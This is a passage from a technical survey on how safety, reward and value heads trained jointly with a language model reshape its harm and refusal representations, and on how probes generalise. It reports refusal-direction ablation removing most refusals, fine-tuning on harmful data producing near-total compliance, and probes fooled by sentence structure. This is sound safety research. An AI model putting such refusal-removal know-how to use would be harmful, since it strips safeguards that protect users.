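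A linear safety head pushes all these kinds of unsafe text along its single direction, w. Suppose harmful content sits at (1, 0), unsafe tool use at (0, 1) and harmless text at (0, 0). The head's direction is then proportional to (1, 1). If training moves both kinds of unsafe text one unit along it while harmless text stays put, they end up at about (1.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.7). The cosine between the two harm directions rises from 0 to 0.71. The distance between the two kinds is unchanged, since both moved by the same amount, but each now has a component along the other's original direction.

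### Four possible effects

A safety head could amplify the existing harm direction, rotate it, add a new direction, or merge harm with something that correlates with the labels, such as topic, tone or refusal wording. In the table, the first coordinate is the old harm direction. Before training, the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless text was (2, 0).

| Effect | Example of new gap | Angle from old direction | Identifying observation, relative to a generation-only run |
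|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | (4, 0) | 0° | The classes are further apart along the old direction |
| Rotation | (1, 1.7) | 60° | The old direction separates the classes less well, but a new probe works |
| Addition | (2, 3.5) | 60° | The old direction works as before, and a new probe does better once the old direction is removed |
| Merging | (2, 3.5) | 60° | Harmless text with the correlated property scores as more harmful |

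The angle alone cannot distinguish rotation, addition and merging. Rotation and addition differ in whether the old direction still separates the classes. Addition and merging differ only in whether the second coordinate already represented something else, so they can look identical on data like the training set. The gap between classes should also be measured relative to the spread within each class, so that a change of scale does not look like amplification.

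Small angles between estimated directions may be noise. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that refusal directions estimated from resampled prompts mostly had cosines above 0.9 (angles below 26°), but 0.7 to 0.8 (37° to 46°) in some layers of a Qwen model. Directions can be more stable within a single category of harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), repeated estimates from just 32 prompts of each kind typically had cosines of at least 0.95 (angles of at most about 18°).

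### How far the directions move without a head

Training without a safety head also moves these directions, often a long way.

| Change to the model | Direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to chat model, three families | harm | 17–39° |
| Base model to chat model, Gemma-3 | harm | 73° |
| Editing out refusal, four families | harm | 11–42° |
| Three ordinary tasks in turn, Llama-3-8B | refusal | about 27° |
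| Three ordinary tasks in turn, Mistral-7B | refusal | about 43° |
| Tuning on harmful data, five code models | harm | 54.4° on average |

The first three rows are from Llorente-Saguer. The next two are from *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, in which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained chat models on code, German summaries and science questions. The last is from *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026). Two Llama models in that study moved the most, by 69° and 72°.

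These studies used different tokens, layers and prompts, so their angles are not strictly comparable. Even so, a 40° rotation after joint training would be evidence of an effect from the head only if the generation-only run produced a smaller rotation.

The angle by which the refusal direction shifts also depends on the stage of training and the layer. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten epochs. They found that the direction moved fastest in the first epoch and always moved strongly in the deeper layers.

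Du, Fan and colleagues suspect that this drift makes models less safe. To test this, they penalized changes in each hidden state's component along the original refusal direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and harmful answers without hurting task performance. However, the penalty applied to every layer and every answer token, so it may have helped by limiting how much training changed the model in general.

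Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a model's refusal direction can rotate substantially whether the model becomes more or less likely to answer harmful requests. The original Mistral model answered 52% of harmful test requests. After ordinary training, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.74 with the original, and it answered 70%. When they mixed in 500 safety examples, mostly refusals of harmful requests, the cosine was 0.72, but the model answered only 1%. When they instead trained it to match the original model's outputs on those 500 examples, the cosine was 0.98 and it answered 47%, so keeping the original refusal direction also kept most of the original model's failures to refuse.

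### When every unsafe example is also rude

Merging is the hardest effect to notice because the head can fit its training data perfectly. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state represents harm and another represents rudeness, and that rudeness moves the hidden state twice as far as harm does. Suppose also that all the unsafe training examples are rude and all the safe ones are polite. A head that starts at zero learns weights for harm and rudeness in the ratio 1 to 2. At one point in training, the weights might be 2 for harm and 4 for rudeness, with a bias of −5.

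| Text | Hidden state | Training label | Head's p_unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude and harmful | (1, 2) | unsafe | 0.99 |
| Polite and harmless | (0, 0) | safe | 0.01 |
| Polite and harmful | (1, 0) | none | 0.05 |
| Rude and harmless | (0, 2) | none | 0.95 |

The head classifies every training example correctly but gets both held-out kinds wrong, because it has mostly learned to detect rudeness. Adding more examples of the two kinds already in the training set would not help.

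In joint training, this mistake also changes the backbone. Suppose a linear backbone has one input for harmful content and one for rudeness, each equal to 1 when present, and a training step moves the rude and harmful example by (0.2, 0.4), along the head's direction. Because the two inputs are always on together, the step adds half of that movement, (0.1, 0.2), to each input's vector. Polite harmful text then moves from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.2), and rude harmless text moves from (0, 2) to (0.1, 2.2). The angle between the two falls from 90° to 77°.

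Harm and rudeness are now entangled in the features that generation uses. If a later layer uses the second coordinate as a measure of rudeness, polite harmful text will register as somewhat rude. The generation loss counteracts this only if its training text includes examples of harm without rudeness or rudeness without harm.

One can use the same two kinds of held-out text to detect damage to the backbone. Pairs that differ in harm but share a tone give a harm direction, and pairs that differ in rudeness but share a level of harm give a rudeness direction. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is higher than in the generation-only run, the head has probably moved them closer together. For refusal wording, one can use harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

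Real datasets have correlations this strong. In the data Llorente-Saguer used to fit harm directions, every harmful prompt ended in a full stop and almost no harmless prompt did. Before Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, checking for it alone distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for detecting malicious prompts in chat models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The false alarm rate was 40% to 80% on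 harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Llorente-Saguer's directions did much better on alarming but harmless questions from the same source, with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. The two results are compatible because AUROC measures only ranking. A probe can rank nearly all harmless questions below the harmful ones and still place many of the harmless ones above its threshold. The studies also used different layers and ways of combining tokens.

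Wang and colleagues' results show that a safety head could easily fit the wording of typical safety data. If it did, its gradient in joint training would strengthen the features that represent wording. Their probes did not change the backbone, so the results don't show that a safety head would merge features.

### Would more heads separate the features?

One remedy might be to add heads for other properties, such as rudeness. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a theorem that partly supports this idea. In their setting, a model observes D hidden factors through noise, and each task is to decide which side of a straight boundary the factors lie on. If the model gives the correct probabilities for at least D tasks, and the boundaries face in enough different directions to span the space, its internal state must contain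 an estimate of every factor. With sigmoid-like outputs, a linear probe can read that estimate approximately. If there are also many more tasks than factors and the boundaries are random, the model represents the factors along roughly orthogonal directions.

The proof locates the estimate using its distances from the task boundaries. Each probability gives one of these distances, in units of noise. Suppose the first task asks whether harm is above 0, and the correct probability is 0.84. The estimate of harm is then one unit above the boundary, at 1. A second task asks whether 0.6 × harm + 0.8 × rudeness is above 0, and its probability is 0.5. The estimate therefore lies on that boundary, so rudeness is −0.75. One task alone would leave rudeness unknown. Without noise, both probabilities would be 0 or 1 and would not indicate distance.

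For safety heads, the condition on boundaries matters most. If all rude examples are unsafe and all polite ones are safe, a rudeness head gets the same labels as the safety head and adds no information. The rudeness head helps only if the data contain text that is polite but harmful or rude but harmless, and such text would also help the safety head.

Small recurrent networks and GPT-2-style transformers learned to represent factors separately when trained on enough artificial tasks. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021), an earlier study of networks with a shared backbone, also found that training on several tasks seems to encourage this separation. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves a related result for when a penalty forces each head to use only a few features.

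None of this work tested a safety head on a pretrained language model. Next-token prediction already amounts to many classification tasks, which may be why harm is easy to read from base models' internal representations. The theorem also does not cover how training one more head on badly correlated labels changes a backbone that already separates the factors.

### Information the model has but does not use

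A model can contain information about harm and still comply with harmful requests. Tian and colleagues tuned three code models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, then fitted new harm probes. The probes' AUROC stayed above 0.97 in late layers, yet the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal largely survived this kind of training.

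To find out whether a direction matters, one has to intervene on it. Ablation removes a hidden state's component along a direction:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on that direction.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated each model's own current refusal direction at every layer. This removed 69% of refusals in the original Llama-3-8B and 65% after ordinary training. After training with the 500 safety examples, the model refused every harmful prompt in the test, and ablation removed only 6% of refusals, so refusal had come to depend mostly on something other than this direction. The direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the original, so the angle between them was little indication of the change.

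Ablation at a single layer can also mislead because later layers can rebuild a harm signal from components that a probe for general harm would miss. When Park and colleagues added a category direction that was orthogonal to general harm at one layer, the hidden states usually became more aligned with general harm in later layers. A good intervention should cover several layers and include random directions as a control, as theirs did.

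### Concept-bottleneck language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained concept outputs jointly with generation. They added two parallel layers to Llama3-8B. Each neuron in the first layer represents a named concept, such as sports news. The second layer has no labels and carries everything else that generation needs. The language-model head takes both layers' outputs as input.

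The difficulty is that the head can ignore the concept neurons if the unlabelled layer contains the same information. To prevent this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform. The full objective is

L = L_concept + L_token + L_uniform + L_classifier + a penalty on weights

The first two terms correspond to a classifier loss and a generation loss. The next two keep concept information out of the unlabelled layer.

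The table compares models with and without this extra training. Steering success is how often the generated text matched a concept after the researchers set that concept's neuron to a high value. The chance rate is calculated as if the text were equally likely to match any class.

| Dataset | Detection with / without | Steering with / without | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% | 50% |
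| Yelp reviews | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% | 50% |
| News topics | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% | 7% |

The extra losses made steering far better but left detection almost the same. With joint training alone, the concept neurons were excellent detectors but had limited influence on the text. Sun and colleagues describe steering without the extra losses as close to random. That matches the results on film reviews, but steering was clearly above chance on the other datasets, so generation did make some use of the neurons.

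Separation may also lower the quality of the generated text. The text was slightly less predictable to another language model on three datasets and much less predictable on film reviews, where perplexity rose from 59 to 116.

An ordinary safety head is even less likely to affect generation, because the language-model head does not read its output. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with separate neurons for harmful requests and toxic responses. It detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy, but users could still steer it towards benign or toxic answers through the response neurons, with an overall success rate of 91%.

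### Does a better detector make a safer model?

A safety head that changes how a model represents harm could plausibly also change which requests the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harm direction to harmless prompts made chat models refuse them, so refusal depends at least partly on how strongly the model represents harm. If a safety head strengthened that representation for harmful requests, the model might refuse more of them. It might also refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, especially if the head had led the model to represent harm and alarming wording in the same way.

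Tian and colleagues' results show that this link can break, since a more accurate detector would hardly have helped their tuned models. Their successful defence instead trained the model's output, by keeping the probabilities of the first response token close to the original model's and training the model to produce complete refusals. This cut harmful compliance from 95% to 23%, averaged over five models and three tests. The harm direction also rotated less, by 20.4° instead of 54.4°, though the objective did not control its angle.

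*HARC* (2026) instead describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harm and refusal directions across prompt and response positions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. This suggests that tying the recognition of harm to refusal is more promising than improving recognition alone.

SafeKey remains the best direct evidence that detection heads can make a model safer, but Zhou and colleagues did not intervene on the harm signal. A direct test would be to reduce the harm signal in the model trained with heads to its level in the generation-only model and see whether the extra safety disappears. If the extra safety remained, it must have come from some other change in the backbone.

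## Experiments with reward and value heads

A reward model is a language model with a scalar head, which turns a hidden state into a single number instead of a label. Developers use that number to grade a chat model's answers during training. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model preferred one answer, y_c, to the other, y_r. The usual loss is

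L_reward = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where r is the head's score for an answer to prompt x. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The function σ turns it into a probability of 0.69 that the first answer is better, and the loss is 0.37.

With a linear head, this loss pushes the preferred answer's hidden state along the head's weight vector w and the rejected answer's in the opposite direction, each with a strength of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. A safety head separates safe and unsafe texts in much the same way. But the reward loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so moving both hidden states by the same amount doesn't change it, whereas a safety head is trained on a separate label for each text. Preferences also combine many qualities, such as accuracy, tone and harmlessness.

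The more important difference is that developers usually stop using a reward model to generate text, so ordinary reward training is classifier fine-tuning, with no generation loss to limit changes in the backbone. A few experiments have kept the language-model head and trained it alongside the reward head, which is much closer to joint training with a safety head.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

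Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, set out to prevent the feature distortion that a randomly initialised head can cause. Their Generalizable Reward Model puts a reward head and the original language-model head on the same hidden states and minimises

L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_reg

L_reg is a text-generation loss, and α is 0.01 by default. They tried three versions of L_reg, all computed on the same preference pairs:

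- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): −log σ(β log π(y_c | x))
- DPO: −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])
- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x) / π(y_r | x)])

Here π is the probability that the language-model head gives to a whole answer, π_ref is the original model's probability, and β is 0.1.

The text loss may still matter even though the reward loss has 99 times its weight. For a long answer, log π is a large negative number, so the SFT version of the text loss is almost exactly −β log π. If the code adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens, as the formula implies, a 200-token answer puts a weight of about 0.2 on its average token loss (0.01 × 0.1 × 200). Yang, Ding and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss, −log π(y_c | x), which worked about as well with α at 0.001. This fits the estimate, since 0.001 is the product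 of the SFT version's α and β (0.01 × 0.1).

They derive the text losses from an imagined adversary, a language model that tries to earn as much reward as possible while staying close to a reference model. The best such adversary is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Solving for r gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' rewards, so the reward loss becomes the DPO loss. Penalising the adversary's success gives an SFT loss if preferred answers have an average reward of zero. In this derivation, π* and r are the same function written in two ways. The actual model replaces π* with a separate language-model head, so the derivation motivates the text losses but does not guarantee that they protect anything.

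### Results by amount of data

The main experiments used Gemma-2B, trained with LoRA adapters on up to 400,000 preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly. Unified-Feedback is the source of the training data, and the other two test sets are out-of-distribution. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers. The two-head model uses the SFT loss.

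| Training pairs | Test | Frozen backbone | Reward loss alone | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
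| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning beat the frozen backbone on data similar to its training data but lost to it by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, as feature distortion predicts. The two were level on MT-Bench, however, so only one of the two outside tests supports distortion, and with more data neither does. The frozen backbone hardly improved even with 50 times as many pairs. This suggests that general preferences, unlike harm in ShieldHead, are not easy to read from a chat model's existing hidden states, and that the backbone has to change to represent them.

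The two-head model did best in every row, but it also used a reward head with two layers and 1,024 units between them, while ordinary fine-tuning used a linear head. RewardBench, a broader out-of-distribution test, provides a cleaner comparison because Yang, Ding and colleagues also ran a two-head version with a linear reward head there, with α set to 0.001. All the scores below come from models with linear reward heads.

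| Base model | Training pairs | Average, reward loss alone | Average, with SFT loss | Safety, reward loss alone | Safety, with SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 40,000 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 400,000 | 68.2 | 71.5 | 73.8 | 80.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40,000 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 86.3 |

The text loss still helps by 3 to 10 points on average when the heads match. In the safety category, which is closest to a safety head's task, the larger model with plenty of data gained nothing from it. A generation loss seems to help the head most when labelled data are scarce.

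The choice of text loss matters more when there is less training data. With 400,000 pairs, the three text losses did about equally well. With 40,000, DPO raised the HHH-Alignment score only from 70.3 to 71.6, while SFT raised it to 78.7. A Gemma-2B model with a linear head, trained on 40,000 pairs using DPO without a reference model, scored 61.7 on RewardBench, below the 64.5 of ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because its reasoning score fell from 64.8 to 51.2.

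### Why does the text loss help?

A text loss might preserve pretrained features, as Yang, Ding and colleagues intended. But their SFT loss trains the model to write the preferred answers, so it may simply teach the backbone more about preferences. One of their experiments helps separate these explanations by replacing the preferred answers in the text loss with an equal amount of text from ordinary web pages, books and papers, which carries no information about which answers people preferred.

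With 400,000 pairs, the model trained with ordinary text scored 79.2 on HHH-Alignment, almost the same as the model trained with preferred answers. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5, about halfway between ordinary fine-tuning (70.3) and the standard two-head model (78.7). So a good part of the benefit doesn't require extra preference information. He and colleagues' RoBERTa classifiers did better with pretraining text than with task text, perhaps because the runs with pretraining text also trained the model to match its original predictions.

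In a sweep of the text-loss weight α from 0 to 0.1, intermediate values gave higher out-of-distribution scores than either 0 or 0.1. The run with α = 0 presumably kept the two-layer reward head, in which case the larger head alone does not explain the gains.

Yang, Ding and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of up to 405 answers per prompt, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the full dataset. With Mistral-7B, the two-head model's picks reached a score of 1.5 and the ordinary model's reached 0.5, on a scale that started at 0. Picking from so many answers favours those that a reward model mistakenly rates highly, so the two-head model's higher score supports the accuracy results.

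None of these experiments measured hidden states. Better ranking of unfamiliar answers would be expected if the text loss preserved useful features. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives theoretical support for this link by describing a setting in which a reward head fits its training pairs perfectly and can generalise to new answers through the hidden states. However, the text loss could also improve accuracy by limiting overfitting in some other way.

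The comparison also lacks a generation-only run, so it can't show how the reward head affects generation, which is the relevant effect for a safety head. It measures only how the language loss affects the reward head.

### Joint Reward Modeling

*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar two-head design to image editing and does measure hidden states. The model, based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, takes an original image, an instruction and an edited image. A reward head uses the hidden state of a special token at the end of the input to score how well the edit follows the instruction and how good it looks. The language-model head learns to write a critique of the edit, using 200,000 training critiques written by GPT-5. After training, the developers use only the reward head.

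The loss is again (1 − α) L_rank + α L_LM, but with α = 0.7. The table shows accuracy on two tests of image-editing judgement as α varies.

| Test | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward-Bench | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.847 |
| MMRB2 | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.709 |

The language loss did no clear harm at a weight of α = 0.9, whereas α = 0.1 was already too high for the Generalizable Reward Model. The two losses have different scales in the two studies, so the values of α are not comparable. The critiques are also unusually well suited to the reward head, because they explain the qualities it has to score.

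Yang, Long and colleagues tested how much the content of the text matters by changing it and keeping everything else the same.

| Text for the language loss | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.652 | 46.9 |
| Neutral captions | 0.823 | 0.671 | 78.7 |
| Critiques of other examples | 0.683 | 0.592 | – |
| Critiques written without seeing the human score | 0.840 | 0.682 | – |
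| Critiques written to justify the human score | 0.851 | 0.693 | 91.8 |

The standard critiques could have leaked the preference labels into the language loss, since GPT-5 was given each edit's score when it wrote them. Withholding the score removed only 0.011 of the 0.059 gain on EditReward-Bench, so leakage accounts for little of the gain. Neutral captions, which do not evaluate the edit, produced about half of the gain.

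Shuffling the critiques among the examples made the model perform much worse than one trained without any text. Unrelated web text was beneficial in the earlier study, but a model can learn to predict that text correctly, while a critique of a different image trains it to ignore the image it is given. A generation loss evidently protects a backbone only if the input helps the model predict the text.

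The effective rank of the hidden states nearly doubled with the full critiques. This is rare direct evidence that a language loss changes the geometry of a backbone with a scalar head, and it fits the expectation that a ranking loss alone favours few directions. But it doesn't establish collapse, because Yang, Long and colleagues give no effective rank for the backbone before training. The ranking loss may have removed variety, or the critiques may have added it. The ranking-only model's lower rank could also come from stretching along the reward direction.

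The rank of 79 reported for captions is also doubtful, because the reported entropy of 4.10 implies a rank of about 60. The other two models' entropies match their ranks. Either value for captions falls between the ranks of the other two models.

The language-model head remained usable after joint training. When its critiques guided corrections to faulty edits by the image editor OmniGen2, average scores on one editing benchmark rose from 6.42 to 6.78. But the critiques were not compared with those from a model trained without the ranking loss, so the reward head's effect on writing quality is again unknown.

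### Judging and answering through one head

A model can also judge answers without an added head, by writing its scores as text. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to score answers this way and to answer questions in the same reinforcement learning run. For preference data, the model scores several answers, and its reward is Kendall's τ, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. For open-ended instructions, it writes eight answers, scores them itself, and uses the scores as rewards. For reasoning problems, the reward comes from a program that checks the answers.

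The baseline used a separate judge model that wrote scores in the same way but stayed fixed while the answering model trained. RewardBench measures how well a model judges, and AlpacaEval measures how well it follows instructions. The ratios are the proportions of preference, reasoning and instruction data.

| Training | RewardBench | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judge | 83.6 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
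| One model, 1:1:0 | 85.2 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| One model, 1:0:1 | 84.7 | 43.1 | 28.6 |
| One model, 1:1:1 | – | 44.8 | 35.7 |

Lu and colleagues report gains in both judging and answering, but their headline figures of 85.2 and 44.8 come from different runs. The balanced mix has no published RewardBench score. One model trained without reasoning data beat the baseline on both RewardBench and AlpacaEval but lost 4 points in mathematics.

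The run without instruction data is the most relevant to a shared backbone. Its mathematics improved, but its AlpacaEval score was 10 points below the untuned model's 41.6. The model kept the quality of its ordinary answers only when instruction data was included alongside the judging and reasoning data. A generation loss in joint training likewise depends on its data covering the abilities to be preserved.

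The comparison with a safety head is inexact in other ways. Judging through the language-model head produces gradients at many tokens and in many directions, and Zhu and colleagues' measurements suggest that reinforcement learning may interfere less than supervised training. Lu and colleagues' results show that judging and answering can coexist in one backbone, but they provide little information about a linear head trained on fixed labels.

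### Value heads share a backbone with a model that still acts

In reinforcement learning, a value head predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. Training uses the prediction as a baseline. If the head predicts 0.5 and the actual reward is 1, the actions did better than expected and become more likely. The part of the model that chooses actions is the policy, which in a language model is the ordinary text generator. With a squared loss and a linear head,

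L_value = (V − R)², ∂L_value/∂h = 2(V − R) w

where V is the prediction and R the reward that followed. This is again an error times a weight vector. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value head is in effect a classifier that predicts success.

Value heads resemble safety heads more than reward heads do in one respect. When a value head shares a backbone with the policy, the model must keep generating while the value loss changes its features. But the value head's targets change as the policy improves, and its predictions enter the policy's loss, so it can influence the policy even from a separate network.

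In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared shared and separate networks on 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They estimated mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about another quantity. The table shows how mutual information changed when the policy and the value head each got their own network.

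| What the features reveal | Policy's features | Value head's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

So the shared features were a compromise between two quite different feature sets. The compromise also hurt performance, as separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

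Garcin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an assembly line on which an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. To act well, the agent needs to know only whether the current part is defective. Value, the future reward of a perfect agent, depends on how many parts are left. Features that keep only the number of remaining parts would predict value perfectly but be useless for choosing an action. Similarly, a safe-or-unsafe label is not enough to choose the next word. But the example assumes that features keep only what their task needs, and a pretrained language model has thousands of dimensions that can hold both kinds of information.

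After the policy was separated from the value head, its features contained 37% more information about future reward, even though the value loss no longer reached them. Garcin and colleagues attributed this mainly to the training data. The value head's predictions led the policy to situations that contained more information about future reward, while the share of that information captured by the policy's features did not change significantly. The same problem applies to language models, because a jointly trained model and a generation-only model may write different text. Researchers should therefore compare the models' hidden states on identical text.

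### Phasic Policy Gradient

The gains from separate networks do not imply that a value loss always harms the policy's features. Phasic Policy Gradient, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2021, deliberately trains value information into them, but at separate times. In the shared-network version, each cycle has two phases:

1. The policy trains on its own loss. The value head trains too, but its gradient does not reach the backbone.
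2. The value loss updates the backbone, using data from many earlier rounds at once. A KL penalty keeps the policy's action probabilities close to what they were.

The method outperformed ordinary training with a shared network. Garcin and colleagues note that this seems odd given their other results, because removing the value loss from the policy's features also helped, yet this method applied that loss four times as often. They attribute the difference to the variety of the data. When they varied the amount of data in the second phase, performance rose only with large, diverse batches. The extra updates alone mainly made the features more specific to the training levels.

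If this carries over to language models, the variety of the labelled text may matter as much as λ. Safety datasets are often narrow. SafeKey's, for example, has fewer than 2,000 queries. But these game-playing networks start with random weights, so their features are still forming when training on the value loss begins, while a pretrained backbone already has many more learned features that this training could damage.

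### Value heads in language models

There is less evidence from language models, partly because developers have tended to avoid sharing weights between the value model and the generator. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the typical value model as a separate copy of the language model with a scalar head, so its loss cannot update the generator's weights. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), most recent methods have dropped the value model and use a baseline computed from several answers to the same prompt.

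*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) is an exception. Its method trains Qwen2.5 models to use search and calculation tools, with a two-layer value head on the same backbone as the policy. The head predicts the chance of a correct final answer before and after each tool use. Before any policy training, Kumar, Wu and Suley train the value head and backbone together, with the backbone at a tenth of the head's learning rate. They call this warm-up essential because otherwise "early random critic gradients corrupt the shared backbone".

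The table shows the percentage of questions that 7-billion-parameter models answered correctly on HotpotQA, a test whose questions need two searches. The baseline's value model has a frozen backbone, so its loss cannot damage any features. The scores in the first two rows come from single runs, and those in the last row are averages over three runs.

| Warm-up of the value head | Shared backbone | Baseline with frozen value backbone |
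|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 37.5 |
| Randomly chosen examples | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| Selected examples | 47.9 | 42.8 |

Warm-up added 8.7 points with the shared backbone. It also added 5.3 points in the baseline, where the value head cannot corrupt the backbone, so better value predictions probably explain much of the gain. They may explain all of it, because the shared method credits each tool use with the change between two predictions and so depends more on their accuracy. The listed settings also start the value head's last layer at zero, which would keep its first gradient from reaching the backbone. The experiment is consistent with corruption but cannot confirm it. A direct test would skip the warm-up and block the value head's gradient from the backbone.

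*SAPO* (2026) uses a different safeguard for a language model that learns policy and value together, scaling down the targets for the value predictions. Removing the scaling reduced success on a set of simulated household tasks more than removing any of the other three components tested, in models of both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Results also varied more between runs. Large targets cause large errors early in training, and therefore large gradients, so interference with the policy is a plausible cause. However, the experiment did not measure gradients or features, and badly scaled targets could also have made the value predictions themselves worse.

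A simpler option is to block the value gradient from reaching the backbone. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, does this to keep the value loss from distorting the features that its policy needs, but does not compare it with letting the gradient through. Whether blocking hurts performance depends on how well a head can predict value from features that its loss did not shape. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that three kinds of internal signal from a fixed policy each predicted the policy's success on new prompts, and that combining them worked best. So in language models, much of the information that a value head needs is available before its loss has changed the backbone.

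## Experiments with heads that detect harm and false statements

ShieldHead, a safety head by Xuan and colleagues, shows how much a head can detect without changing the model. They almost certainly froze the backbone, since they count only the head's weights as trainable and use no generation loss.

With Gemma2-9B as the backbone, ShieldHead's average F1 score was 79.3 on harmful prompts and 84.3 on harmful responses. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A version of the guard model WildGuard, made by fine-tuning the same Gemma model on the same dataset, scored 77.1 and 82.9, so fine-tuning the backbone brought no clear advantage here. The backbone's size also made little difference, since ShieldHead scored 78.2 and 83.6 on a Gemma model with only 2 billion parameters.

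The size of the head made more difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, going from one layer to five raised F1 from 76.5 to 81.1 on prompts and from 78.7 to 83.7 on responses. Even the one-layer head has about 33 million weights, while a linear head would need about 8,000, so these scores don't show how much information a linear head could extract. But some of the information about harm evidently takes computation to extract. If a linear head trains jointly with the backbone, the backbone can take over that computation, which would improve detection without the model learning anything new about harm.

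There is also room for improvement. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, the Gemma2-9B version missed 32% of the harmful prompts.

### A head for made-up names and dates

Obeso and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how a detection head affects a language model's outputs. Their head flags false names, dates and citations. To get labels for training it, they had Claude 4 Sonnet check about 25,000 answers from five models, using web search for the long ones. When they tested this labelling method on text with errors they had inserted, it caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. These labelling mistakes limit how well any head trained on the labels can perform.

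The head is linear and reads a layer at about 95% of the model's depth, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The LoRA adapters are in the layers before it. The head's loss is

L_head = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy. The first sum runs over tokens i and the second over names, dates and other details s, each of which may span several tokens. The label y is 1 for a false detail and 0 otherwise, p is the head's score, and aᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled detail and 1 elsewhere. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the loss shifts from covering every token to covering only the highest-scoring token in each detail.

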